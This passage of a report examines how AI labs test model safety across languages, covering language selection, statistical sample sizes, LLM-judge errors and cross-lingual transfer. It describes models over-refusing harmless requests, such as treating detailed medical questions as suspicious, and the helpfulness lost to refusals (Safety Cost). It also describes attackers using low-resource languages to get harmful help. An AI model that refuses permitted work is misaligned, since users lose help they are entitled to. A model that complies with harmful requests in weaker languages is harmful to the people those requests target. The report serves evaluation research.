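Opus 4.6 had its lowest harmless response rate in English, out of seven languages. It refused harmless questions in Arabic and Hindi almost three times as often as in English, which Anthropic described as a slightly different balance of caution between languages. Refusal rates were low in every language (1.09% in Arabic and 0.37% in English). The gap had been wider in Opus 4.5, which refused 1.49% of harmless questions in Hindi and 0.22% in English. By Mythos Preview, the gap had nearly disappeared.

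Perhaps that is why Anthropic had stopped publishing results for each language by September. If so, the timing was odd, because Fable 5.1 failed on more than 5% of harmful requests through the API, which leaves much more room for languages to differ than there was with Opus 4.6. Anthropic presumably has the numbers, since it ran the test in all seven languages.

The seven-language test is also easy. Anthropic called it nearly saturated, meaning that recent models get almost everything right, and built a harder version entirely in English. The harder version had 140,000 prompts, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless ones in each of 14 policy areas, compared with 6,000 handwritten prompts in the ordinary test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic cut the number to 1,000 of each kind per area and again used only English.

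Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 0.04% of harmless English prompts in Anthropic's ordinary test and 8.50% in the harder one. The harder prompts often included long explanations, such as a medical student describing a clinical placement before asking about the symptoms of chemical exposure, and Sonnet 4.5 tended to treat the extra detail as suspicious. It might refuse similar prompts in Hindi as often, or more often, but Anthropic's published results don't show whether it does. The company generated the harder prompts by machine and could have generated Hindi ones too, though someone would have had to check them.

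### Why these seven

Anthropic gives a reason for one of its language choices, Hindi, which it added after the release of Opus 4.5 as "the most spoken Indic language". The other six languages are the official languages of the United Nations, with Korean in place of Spanish.

The seven languages may have been chosen for variety. They use six scripts, and Spanish, which is not on the list, would add no new script and is similar to French. Number of speakers cannot explain the list, because Spanish has more native speakers than any of the seven except Mandarin. Korean, Russian and Mandarin might also have been included because of hacking groups that work in those languages, or because of paying customers. These explanations are all inferences. The list includes no language spoken mainly in sub-Saharan Africa or South-East Asia.

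Anthropic tests ability in more languages than it tests safety. It tests Fable 5.1 on MILU, a benchmark of knowledge in several Indian languages, but Hindi is the only Indian language in its harmful-request test. The company warns in general terms that the quality of Claude's answers varies by language.

Adding a language to the ordinary test need not take much time. But if Amharic speakers had to check translations of all 6,000 prompts, at one minute each, they would need 100 hours. Under an equal split, that is all the time the team with 300 hours has for Amharic, so none would be left for open-ended probing.

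Anthropic hires crowd workers through outside platforms for preference judgements, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It requires the platforms to pay fairly and follow wellness standards, but does not disclose the number of workers, their languages or their countries. It gives more detail about contractors. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours red-teaming Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards and sent more than 6,500 requests, and a second firm, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts. Anthropic does not break down either total by language.

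These details are from September. Anthropic announced the next version on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the new system card, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful changes to the section on training. Anthropic described its crowd workers in that section of the 5.1 card, so it has probably not added a count of them.

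### OpenAI and the rest

OpenAI's best-known figures on language describe its testers. The GPT-4o red team had more than 100 people and 45 languages, an average of a little over two people per language if each person tested in only one. But OpenAI counted the languages its testers spoke, so Swahili would be included even if its only speaker did all her testing in English.

For GPT-5, in 2025, OpenAI reported safety results on conversations that it had built to resemble production traffic. Its hardest evaluations still draw on production data. A sample of traffic has roughly the same mix of languages as the traffic, so this method divides testing effort roughly by each language's share of use. In the earlier invented example, where 1% of conversations are in Amharic, a test of 1,000 conversations would include ten in Amharic, too few to cover each of twelve kinds of harm even once.

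OpenAI samples its test conversations from traffic, which in effect applies the market-size rule to testing. Anthropic comes close to an equal split by running every prompt in all seven of its languages. Amharic gets little coverage under either approach, with a handful of conversations at OpenAI and none in Anthropic's main test.

The under-18 protections in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* add a division by age, which the GPT-4o red-team figures did not show. Age and language can overlap, as with the boy in Lagos, so neither a result for teenagers that pools languages nor a result for Hindi that pools ages shows how safe a model is for teenagers using Hindi.

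Google gives multilingual safety one line in its model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025), with a single figure for the change since the previous model and no list of languages.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) gives more detail, charting unsafe answers and wrongful refusals separately for eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. These were the languages that Llama 3.1 officially supported, which is a selection rule of sorts. Its weakness is that people also use models in languages their makers don't officially support.

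Cohere made a less obvious choice of languages. Native speakers wrote harmful prompts for its researchers in eight languages, including Serbian and Filipino, and Cohere released the prompts publicly. This was a research project, so it is weak evidence of what the company tests before it ships a product.

The Chinese company DeepSeek has the widest coverage. For its R1 model, it translated a Chinese and English safety test into 50 languages and charted the results for each in a 2025 version of its paper. It translated the whole test into widely used languages and only a sample into less common ones, for a total of 9,330 questions, an average of 187 per language. Models did most of the translating and people corrected it, so DeepSeek covered more languages partly by forgoing prompts written by native speakers, which Cohere paid for.

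| Lab and model | Languages | Safety results by language |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview (early 2026) | Seven | Yes |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | The same seven | No, one pooled rate |
| OpenAI, GPT-4o red team (2024) | 45 spoken by testers | No |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 (2025) | Built to resemble traffic | No |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Several, not listed | No |
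| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | Eight | Yes |
| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | 50 | Yes |

The language counts in the table are not a ranking. A company may learn more from 6,000 handwritten prompts in seven languages than from 187 translated prompts in 50, and OpenAI's count of 45 measures something else.

None of these companies publishes its budget or its red-team hours by language. None explains in detail how it chose its languages, and Anthropic's remark about Hindi is about the fullest explanation available. Companies have occasionally published results by language, most recently in April 2026.

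Publishing which languages have weak safeguards could help attackers, which is a serious reason to withhold results on weapons and hacking. It is a much weaker reason to withhold over-refusal rates, and no reason to withhold why a company picked Korean over Spanish. A company can also publish how long it spent red-teaming a dangerous subject without revealing anything useful to attackers, as Anthropic did when it reported 74 hours. Companies seem more likely to withhold their hours out of embarrassment, because for many languages the figure may be zero.

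### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, set out how companies could choose which languages to test. Its *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) is about catastrophic misuse, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. It acknowledges that safety training rarely happens outside English and, where it does, reaches only a few well-resourced languages.

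The forum wants companies to choose languages by risk, and lists what they should take into account:

- how many people speak the language
- whether it adds a new language family or script to the set
- whether it is low-resource
- how much threat activity there is in the region
- how likely adversaries are to exploit weaker safeguards in it

No company can test all of the world's 7,000 or more languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests that three coverage tiers may be needed. High-priority languages would get what the forum calls full capability. Companies would choose these languages by number of speakers, presence of dangerous groups, variety of language family and script, and available resources. The second tier would get basic capability, and the third, for low-resource languages, would get a minimum safety floor and some targeted research. This would protect the lowest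 tier better than Facebook's election tiers did, because companies would provide the floor in advance, while Facebook's lowest tier had to wait for a moderator to notice a problem.

The forum does not say how many languages belong in each tier, how to weigh one criterion against another, or what a model must do to meet the floor. Two of the criteria also conflict, because low-resource status counts as a reason to pay attention to a language while the top tier favours languages with available resources.

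The team with 300 hours would run into this problem at once. English and Hindi belong in the first tier on almost any reading. Amharic has tens of millions of speakers, its own script and a recent civil war nearby, which are all reasons to put it in the first tier. But it also has few datasets and few experts, which are reasons to put it in the third. A manager following the forum's list could justify spending either 100 hours on Amharic or three.

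The Frontier Model Forum makes an exception for adversarial testing, where it wants wider coverage than for ordinary use. If Claude gives a poor answer about medicine in a language with few users, the harm falls mainly on those users, so their number is a fair guide to how much testing the language deserves. Someone looking for help with a weapon, however, will choose whichever language works, and the victims may speak another. A language with almost no ordinary traffic can therefore be as dangerous as English for this purpose, and traffic is a poor guide to how much adversarial testing it needs.

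This is the strongest idea in the proposal, but it somewhat weakens the case for tiers. If adversaries look for the weakest language, a company that protects its first tier perfectly and its third tier badly is still open to a determined attacker. Red-teaming for weapons would have to start from the bottom tier, or at least sample from it, while testing for everyday harms could start from the top. The forum asks only for a broader threshold. It doesn't work out how much of a budget the exception would take, and with thousands of languages it could take most of it.

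Cheap automated tests in many languages might find the weak spots, and native speakers could then concentrate on those. But the Frontier Model Forum is wary of relying on machine translation or on LLM judges that nobody has checked. It wants each judge validated separately for every language and culture, and native speakers to do the adversarial testing. Meeting these requirements would still take people who know both the language and the subject, and they are in short supply.

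American export controls can shrink the pool further by limiting who may see technical material related to weapons. A company that finds an Amharic-speaking chemist in Addis Ababa may be unable to show her the test questions. A lab can hire a crowdworker for ordinary safety data in a week, but it may need to consult lawyers before hiring someone for this work. Every translator, translation service and annotation platform that handles the questions could also leak them.

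What counts as a failure also changes with the language. For weapons and hacking, the Frontier Model Forum wants companies to measure uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than without it. An answer that repeats the first page of an English web search provides little uplift to someone who reads English. The same answer in Amharic could provide more, if nothing like it exists in Amharic and the person reads no other language. The forum therefore wants a separate baseline for each language, starting with what a web search in that language turns up. Help with obtaining biological materials is also worse in a country that barely regulates them.

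The forum also asks companies to test the model on its own and the finished product separately. If answers are less safe in Hindi, the fault could be in the model, the classifiers around it or both, and each case needs a different fix. Anthropic partly separates the two by reporting results for Claude with and without the claude.ai instructions, but a rate pooled across languages can't show which layer is weak in which language.

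On July 7, the Frontier Model Forum said companies should break results down by language, by dialect or script where relevant, by type of harm, by testing method and by how much graders disagreed, and should avoid a single combined score. Eight weeks later Anthropic, a forum member that had been publishing this kind of table, dropped it and reported one pooled rate for seven languages. The two documents differ somewhat in scope, since most of Anthropic's 16 policy areas do not involve weapons or hacking, and the forum's advice does not bind its members.

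### The New Delhi commitments

Companies had also signed the voluntary New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments in February 2026, around the AI summit that India hosted that month. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the signatories recognise the need to strengthen models' multilingual capabilities and to develop evaluations for under-represented languages and cultural contexts.

A promise like that is hard to break, because a company could keep it with one new test in Tamil or with a hundred native-speaker teams. It also combines two aims that can conflict. Improving a model's Amharic makes it more useful to Amharic speakers but also better at producing fluent threats in Amharic. If the safety work comes a year after the improvement, as Lucas and colleagues fear is common, speakers are exposed to the added risk during that year.

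The published tests show little sign that companies have done what they agreed to do. Anthropic's tests are the easiest to compare across the year, and they covered the same seven languages in September as they had for Opus 4.6. In July, five months after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum still described multilingual coverage as limited, with public tests of weapons and hacking risks concentrated in English. The Forum's proposal is itself a kind of follow-up, since it tells companies how they might build multilingual tests. Companies may also be preparing tests in new languages, since good tests by native speakers take months to write. To get credit for that work, a company would only have to name the languages and say when it expects to finish.

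### What others could borrow

A lab without Amharic testers may have few ready-made tests to use instead, because most openly available safety datasets are only in English. *SafetyPrompts* (2025), a review by Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, counted 144 open datasets for testing and improving the safety of language models. Of these, 113 (78%) were in English only, leaving 31 for all other languages.

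The count gives a dataset of 50 prompts the same weight as one of 50,000, so it measures how often researchers included another language, not how much material exists. Large multilingual datasets exist, but according to the Frontier Model Forum, most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 languages, and many consist of translations from English. Translated tests can miss harms that have no English equivalent. They also become less useful over time. If a model saw the English original during training, it may do well on the Hindi version because it recognises the questions, and the company would learn little about how it handles new ones.

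AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is a more careful project, but it adds languages slowly. It assesses models on 12 kinds of harm in English, French and Chinese, and MLCommons plans to add Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Korean and Japanese. Even when those five are finished, a team that needs an Amharic benchmark will have to write its own.

Big labs can manage without public data because they have private test sets and can pay for more. The shortage of public data matters more to small developers and to outside groups trying to check a lab's work. An Ethiopian organisation that wanted to test Claude in Amharic would have to find writers, graders and subject experts before it could produce any results, and it would have no figure from Anthropic to compare them with.

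## Measuring who is less well protected

A simple way to estimate the safety gap between Amharic and English speakers is to give a model the same harmful requests in both languages and compare how often it gives harmful help. If it does so for 3% of requests in English and 5% in Amharic, the estimated gap is two percentage points.

Both rates can be wrong for reasons that have little to do with how well the model protects people. The team may have used too few prompts or translated them badly. The model may have misunderstood them, or the grader may be worse at reading Amharic than English.

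### What an average hides and what precision costs

Suppose a lab tests seven languages with the same number of harmful prompts in each. The model responds harmlessly to every prompt in six of them and to 93% in the seventh. The pooled harmless response rate is (6 × 100 + 93) / 7, or 99%. If the lab publishes only the pooled rate, readers will see a failure rate of 1%, although the rate for speakers of the seventh language is 7%.

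Anthropic's pooled 94.67% for Claude Fable 5.1 is compatible with much larger differences between languages. If the seven languages count equally, six at 97% and one at about 81% would produce the same figure. There is no sign that Claude is this uneven.

Publishing a separate rate for each language only helps if each rate is precise enough. With 100 prompts per language, true failure rates of 3% and 5% would produce about three failures and five, and chance could easily reverse the order. A standard formula gives the number of prompts that each language needs:

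n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two true failure rates. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the true rates are equal, a team will still report a gap in one test out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the team will detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. The team needs about 1,500 prompts per language to tell 3% from 5%, and about 5,300 to tell 3% from 4%.

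The team with 300 hours could use most of its Amharic hours on measurement. If an Amharic speaker needs one minute to check each translated prompt and two minutes to grade each answer, 1,500 prompts take 75 of the 100 hours that Amharic gets under an equal split. A split by traffic gives Amharic three hours, which is enough for only 60 prompts. Even if the model passed all 60, its true failure rate could be as high as 6%.

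Using the same prompts in both languages can reduce the number of prompts needed, because some are hard in any language and their difficulty partly cancels out in the comparison. An LLM judge can do much of the grading if someone has checked it. But small samples remain common. DeepSeek's average of 187 questions per language is enough to reliably distinguish a 3% failure rate from one of about 10%, but not from one of 5%.

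*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, on 75 harmful prompts in each of six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, for a total of 35 out of 375 in those five languages. This is good evidence that the model was safer in English than in the other five languages as a group, but almost none about which of the five needs the most help, because with only 75 prompts per language, the difference between five unsafe answers and eight could easily be luck.

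### Safe answers that protect nobody

A model that cannot understand a harmful request cannot help much with it, so a grader may record its muddled answer as harmless. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how much this can distort a comparison. In four small models, the share of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% across four lower-resource languages, so speakers of those languages would seem better protected if the failure rate were the only measure.

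But the models refused about a quarter of requests both in English and in the other languages. The share of failed or unusable answers rose from 8.2% in English to an estimated 22.0% in the other languages. When the researchers asked the models to summarise the harmful goals in English, the models recovered 99.2% of the goals written in English but 10.0% to 48.4% of those in the lower-resource languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes a similar effect in Yoruba, where most of the models understood little and therefore looked safer than they were.

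When a model is poor at a language, its answers to harmful requests may be unusable, but this protection disappears as the model improves. A lab might see its Amharic failure rate rise from 3% to 10% between two versions and conclude that its safety training had got worse, when the model had only become better at Amharic. To distinguish the two causes, the lab has to count unusable answers separately from refusals.

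If a harmful prompt becomes harmless in translation, the test counts a model's appropriate answer as a failure, which can raise the failure rate. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (2024) tested five models in the EU's 24 official languages, with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each. A manual check of 19 supposedly harmful prompts that a model had accepted in Latvian found that two had become harmless in translation. The study found higher failure rates in lower-resource languages for two of the five models, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. It found no evidence that the models refused harmless prompts more often in those languages.

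### Taking a failure rate apart

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford University tried to separate these causes. They used MultiJail, a set of 315 English prompts with translations into Chinese, Arabic, Bengali, Thai, Korean, Vietnamese, Italian, Swahili and Javanese. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, each at up to four settings that control how random the answers are, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered all 3,150 prompts ten times, and GPT-5.2 graded the 1.9 million responses.

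Their method, item response theory, comes from research on exams, where it separates the ability of a pupil from the difficulty of a question. Here the pupil is a model and a correct answer is a safe one:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| θ | How safe the model is in general |
| δ | How much safer or less safe this particular model is in this language than in English |
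| β | How hard the prompt is to handle safely in English |
| γ | How much harder the language makes prompts for all models |
| τ | How much harder this prompt is in this language than β and γ would predict |
| α | How sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ | The logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there. If a hypothetical model has θ = 2 and a prompt has β = 0 and α = 1, the chance of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 88%. If the model is slightly weaker in Swahili (δ = −0.3) and Swahili is slightly harder for every model (γ = 0.2), the chance falls to σ(1.5), or 82%. If this prompt is also unusually hard in Swahili (τ = 0.5), it falls to σ(1), or 73%.

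A raw failure rate would show only that failures rose from 12% to 27%. The equation divides that rise among the model, the language and the prompt. If τ is large, a lab may need to check the translation before paying for more training.

Separating γ from τ requires some assumptions beyond the data. If every prompt seems harder in Swahili, the cause could be one large γ or hundreds of separate τs. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the 40 prompts that behaved most alike across languages as fixed points, and assumed that most values of τ were close to zero. In simulations, the method worked well when some prompts were harder outside English and others were easier, but when half were harder and none were easier, it selected worse fixed points than a random draw would have. The values of γ and τ are therefore less certain if translation makes most prompts harder.

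The study's most surprising result is that, even without the equation, plain failure rates were highest in English for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek's model and two of the five for Claude. Grok had by far the largest differences between languages, failing on 22.0% of prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali. For the Grok versions that answer without reasoning first, the rates were 35.4% and 18.8%. OpenAI's models often followed the expected pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese.

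The figure of 22 out of 61 overstates how widespread the result is, because it includes four Grok models four times each. When the researchers counted each model once, six of 16 did worst in English. DeepSeek's model failed on only about 3% of prompts overall, so its weaker result in English probably matters little to users. Still, Claude Opus 4.6 also had its lowest harmless response rate in English in Anthropic's own seven-language test.

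Zhang and colleagues checked whether Grok looked safer in other languages because it had misunderstood the prompts. Misunderstanding explained only 2.2% of its answers in Swahili, Bengali and Javanese, and English was still clearly the worst after correcting for it. They then repeated the study with a second set of prompts, XSafety, and 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English. These included eight fewer Grok configurations and eight more from OpenAI than with the first set. The reversal therefore seems real, but which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

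The researchers could not explain the reversal. English prompts might work better because they were written in English and then translated into the other languages. Zhang and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because XSafety was built differently, although it also relies on translation.

The estimates of τ help find faults in the test itself. The highest value was for a question about hot-wiring a car, which had been mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming one. The judge considered only 43% of the models' answers to it safe. Native speakers rated 945 translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found noticeable problems or worse in 11%. But translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ, so bad translations account for some of the most extreme results but very little of the ordinary gap.

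Some of the English prompts were poor tests too. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 as harmless or mostly harmless, and one asked how to stop criminals from using the writer's credit card. Refusing to answer this is over-refusal, but MultiJail scores it as safe.

After removing the general effect of each language, the researchers found that 44% of the prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. (These shares exclude the 40 fixed points.) The prompts with the largest gaps were more often about theft or weapons than about discrimination. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, sometimes refusing a prompt on one attempt and answering it on the next, so a team that can test each prompt only once will get its least reliable results in these languages, which are also the ones it knows least about.

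The equation might reduce the testing needed. When Zhang and colleagues left out one language and predicted its results from the other nine, the equation ranked a safe answer above an unsafe one 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Such rankings would help a team decide which prompts to try first in Amharic, but they would not show how unsafe the model is in Amharic overall, because the ranking can be good even if every prediction is too optimistic.

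### Why two large studies disagree

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used models in English and 78 low-resource languages and found that safe behaviour in English did not reliably carry over to the others. This agrees with the 2024 MultiJail study, which, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that models were about three times as likely to produce harmful content in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones.

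The conflict with the Stanford result comes partly from how each study counts failures. Migone considers only prompts that a model handled safely in English. This sensibly separates the effect of language from a model's general lack of safety, but it cannot show that English is the weaker language. Suppose a model fails on 35 of 100 prompts in English and on 19 in Bengali, including six that it handled safely in English. The two measures would describe this model differently, and both would be correct. On Migone's measure, it fails on six of 65 prompts in Bengali, or 9%, so safety has failed to carry over. On the Stanford measure, English is much worse, with 35 failures against 19.

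Results also depend on which languages a study tests. Only three or so of the nine non-English languages in MultiJail are low-resource, while all 78 of Migone's are. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) reports that an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba complied with 4.9% of harmful prompts in English, 24.7% in Belarusian and 92.0% in Tajik. An automatic classifier graded the answers, so some of the 92% could be grading errors. But a study that included Belarusian would still find a much smaller problem than one that included Tajik.

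Models have also changed. The 2024 research and the Stanford study used the same prompts but reached different conclusions, which suggests that newer models behave differently. Migone's paper is from October 2026, but its models may be older. In November 2025, Welo Data (2025) announced a study of ten models that also covered 79 languages. If the two share their data, the models are at least a year old. Welo Data supplies multilingual training data, according to MultiLingual's *New Welo Data Research Finds LLM Safety Does Not Reliably Transfer*, so it has a commercial interest in finding gaps, though the gaps may still be real.

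Bad translations and prompts the model doesn't understand are probably more common across 78 low-resource languages than in MultiJail's nine. Migone acknowledges that translation problems are confounded with which languages do worst. These problems could make the gap look larger or smaller, since a mistranslation that makes a harmful prompt harmless creates false failures, while a model's failure to understand a prompt hides real ones.

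The two findings can both be true if models now behave fairly well in widely used languages, of which English is sometimes the weakest, and much less reliably in languages with little data. A lab therefore can't assume that its model is safest in English. The amount of text in a language only roughly predicts the failure rate, so the lab has to test its own model.

### Safety Cost

A model could refuse dangerous requests equally well in English and Arabic but give Arabic speakers vaguer answers to harmless questions. A test with only harmful prompts would miss this loss, which Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, call Safety Cost. They measure it by comparing a safety-trained model with a version of the same model whose refusal behaviour they have removed. Both versions answer a question that sounds sensitive but is harmless, such as how to "kill" a computer program,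 and an LLM judge picks the more helpful answer. For a language L:

Safety Cost(L) = P(the unaligned version's answer is preferred | L)

"Unaligned" here means without the safety behaviour. If the unaligned version wins 40% of the comparisons in Thai, the Safety Cost in Thai is 40%. Subtracting the English figure gives the additional Safety Cost for Thai speakers. A model with poor Thai writes poor Thai in both versions, so its weakness in the language mostly cancels out.

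Yoon and colleagues tested four open models on 300 questions in each language. GPT-4o translated the questions from English into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers.

| Model | Safety Cost in English | Average in the five other languages | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 17.5% | 36.8% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.4% | 39.3% | +10.9 |
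| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.1% | 50.7% | +0.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 57.4% | 47.1% | −10.3 |

Only two of the four models clearly had a higher Safety Cost for people who use other languages than for English speakers, although the paper's summary says this happens "consistently." Llama had almost no difference on average, and Qwen3 had a higher Safety Cost for English speakers. A Safety Cost of 50% means that the safety-trained version and the version it was compared with roughly tied. Gemma had the widest gap between English and other languages, but its safety-trained version still won most of the comparisons outside English.

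Safety training clearly had an effect on Qwen3 in all six languages tested on MultiJail, reducing unsafe answers by 72 percentage points in English and by 65 to 72 points in the other five. There is therefore little evidence for Yoon and colleagues' claim that Qwen3's cost is low in other languages because safety training fails to take effect there.

The paper's most worrying finding is that many language groups get both weaker protection and less helpful answers. Gemma gave unsafe answers to 8.3% of the harmful prompts in Vietnamese and 5.4% in English, and its Safety Cost was 20 points higher in Vietnamese. Llama's unsafe rate was 12.7% in Korean and 7.9% in English, and its Safety Cost was about four points higher in Korean. The researchers say this "double penalty" affects most of the non-English languages, but their published figures show it in roughly half of the 20 combinations of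 model and language.

Many of the differences in protection are small. Gemma's extra failures in Vietnamese came from nine prompts out of 315, which could be chance. The researchers also define protection as the improvement that safety training brings, so a language can count as less well protected even when the finished model is safer in it. Qwen2.5's unsafe rate, for example, fell by less in Thai than in English but ended up lower in Thai (3.2%) than in English (6.7%). The evidence for less helpful answers in Gemma and Qwen2.5 is considerably stronger than the evidence for weaker protection.

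Outright refusals explained most of the safety-trained models' disadvantage on the hardest of the three question sets. On the other two, these models usually answered. The judge still tended to prefer the unaligned version because it gave more practical steps or covered more of the subject, a difference that a count of refusals would not show.

Yoon and colleagues tested several other explanations for the gaps. When they compared only answers of similar length, the gaps shrank by about 30%. On questions with nothing sensitive in them, Gemma's gap fell from 19.3 points to 6.2 and Qwen2.5's disappeared, so the gaps seem to come mainly from safety behaviour. They also trained two copies of a smaller Qwen3 model on data that differed only in 20,000 examples, which were English safety data for one copy and ordinary instructions for the other. Safety Cost was again highest in English, as it was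 for the larger Qwen3. This supports the method, but the experiment did not test the models in which Safety Cost was higher for speakers of other languages.

All the non-English questions were translations, which may sound less natural than questions people write themselves. Native speakers rated the Korean and Chinese translations highly, and one native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese checked the LLM judge. When both the speaker and the judge picked a winner, they agreed 88% to 93% of the time. Nobody did these checks for Vietnamese, Arabic or Thai, and the study includes no language with as little data as Amharic.

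The four models date from 2024 and 2025. Outsiders cannot repeat the test on Claude or GPT because it requires access to a model's weights. The companies have that access and could measure Safety Cost before each release.

### When the grader is the problem

Both studies used LLM judges, as do most large multilingual tests. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes an unusually thorough check of such a judge. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise, which tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with more than 6,000 translated prompts. The ten languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The prompts covered five categories of harm, including privacy, crime and resistance to jailbreaks.

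Singapore ran the prompts in every language and had an LLM judge grade the answers. Experts from the participating countries then reviewed the answers in languages they knew. The automated grades looked broadly comparable across languages, with some exceptions in areas such as privacy. The human reviewers disagreed with those grades in several languages, so a team that relied on the judge alone could have concluded that the models treated everyone much the same.

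The network singles out Telugu and Farsi as languages where the judge had trouble, and suggests that a lack of training data may be the reason. The Frontier Model Forum reports the largest disagreements in Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of data, so a lab shouldn't assume that its judge works well in every well-resourced language.

The human reviewers' judgments were an imperfect standard too. Reviewers found that even detailed instructions left room for interpretation, and some languages had few reviewers to check one another's work. The reported results also came from a single run in each language.

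In the Stanford study, two authors graded 30 answers per language to check GPT-5.2. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Average agreement was 0.96 in English, 0.74 in Javanese, 0.73 in Bengali and 1.0 in Swahili. The Swahili score is less reassuring than it looks because the graders read the answers through Google Translate, and a sample of 30 probably contained only a few unsafe ones. Native speakers helped with Chinese, Thai and Bengali.

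Switching judges can also change a failure rate by more than the gap a team is trying to measure. When Zhang and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge on a subset of answers, the failure rate of GPT-4o mini rose from 6.6% to 9.7%. This would matter less for comparing languages if a judge were equally strict in all of them, but three LLM judges agreed with one another less often in Javanese and Bengali than in English.

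A judge can even report almost the right failure rate while misgrading many individual answers. Suppose 75 of 1,500 Amharic answers (5%) are unsafe, and the judge catches 45 of them but wrongly flags 28 safe ones. It reports 73 failures, or 4.9%, which is almost the true rate. Yet it has missed 30 unsafe answers, and more than a third of the answers it flagged are safe. If the lab uses those grades as safety data, it will train the model on the mistakes. To find them, an Amharic speaker has to read a sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it flagged.

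Subtle harms are even harder to measure. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites research in 28 languages in which models used as judges had difficulty recognising harm that depended on context, especially bias and small everyday insults. For the same reason, these judges are most likely to miss ethnic threats made in words whose dictionary meanings are harmless.

### Translated prompts and native-authored ones

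Translated prompts are cheap, and they also make comparisons between languages more reliable. If a model gets the same 1,500 requests in English and Amharic, a difference in the results can't come from one set having been written to be harder. Native-authored prompts, which speakers of a language write from scratch, usually have no matching English version. If a model fails on 10% of prompts written in Addis Ababa and 5% of those written in California, the Ethiopian writers may have been better at finding weaknesses.

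Translated prompts carry over the concerns of whoever wrote the originals. MultiJail includes a request for an American politician's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers to examine 30 prompts that had perfect translations but extreme values of τ. In 12 of them, the speakers found that the idea was foreign to their culture or the request came across differently, for example as less threatening. The sample is small, but it shows that an accurately translated prompt can still test something different from the original.

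The team could also translate every question in an American test and still not ask about an Ethiopian ethnic insult or a fake job offer common in Addis Ababa. Safety filters may miss such local harms too. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* cites 2026 research in which English-centred filters became much less accurate once the prompts were fully adapted to African languages.

In Singapore's AI safety red-teaming challenge in late 2024, unlike in the joint exercise, participants wrote their own prompts. More than 350 people from nine Asian countries tested language models for cultural bias in English and in their regional languages. They could ask about stereotypes of local ethnic groups or occupations that a translated American test would not mention. But because they were trying to make the models fail, their success rates don't show how often ordinary users would meet the same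 bias. The results also don't allow a fair comparison between languages, because the prompts differed from country to country.

A lab that wants to measure a gap and also find out what it has missed needs both prompts that match across languages and prompts written by native speakers. Zhang and colleagues found no existing dataset that is written by native speakers, comparable across languages and free of ambiguous prompts. LinguaSafe, which covers 12 languages, comes fairly close by mixing translated, adapted and native-written prompts, but the native-written ones have no matching versions in the other languages. A lab could make matching versions by having Amharic speakers write prompts about local dangers, for example, and then translating those into English. It could then test whether the model protects English speakers better than Amharic speakers on questions that come from Ethiopia.

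## How far safety work in one language protects speakers of others

Cross-lingual transfer is the extent to which training in one language changes a model's behaviour in another. It determines whether a lab that divides safety training unevenly among languages also protects their speakers unevenly. If safety training in English also taught a model to refuse dangerous requests in Amharic, a lab could spend nearly all its training effort on English without neglecting Amharic speakers. But if the training changed only how the model behaved in English, it would not protect Amharic speakers at all.

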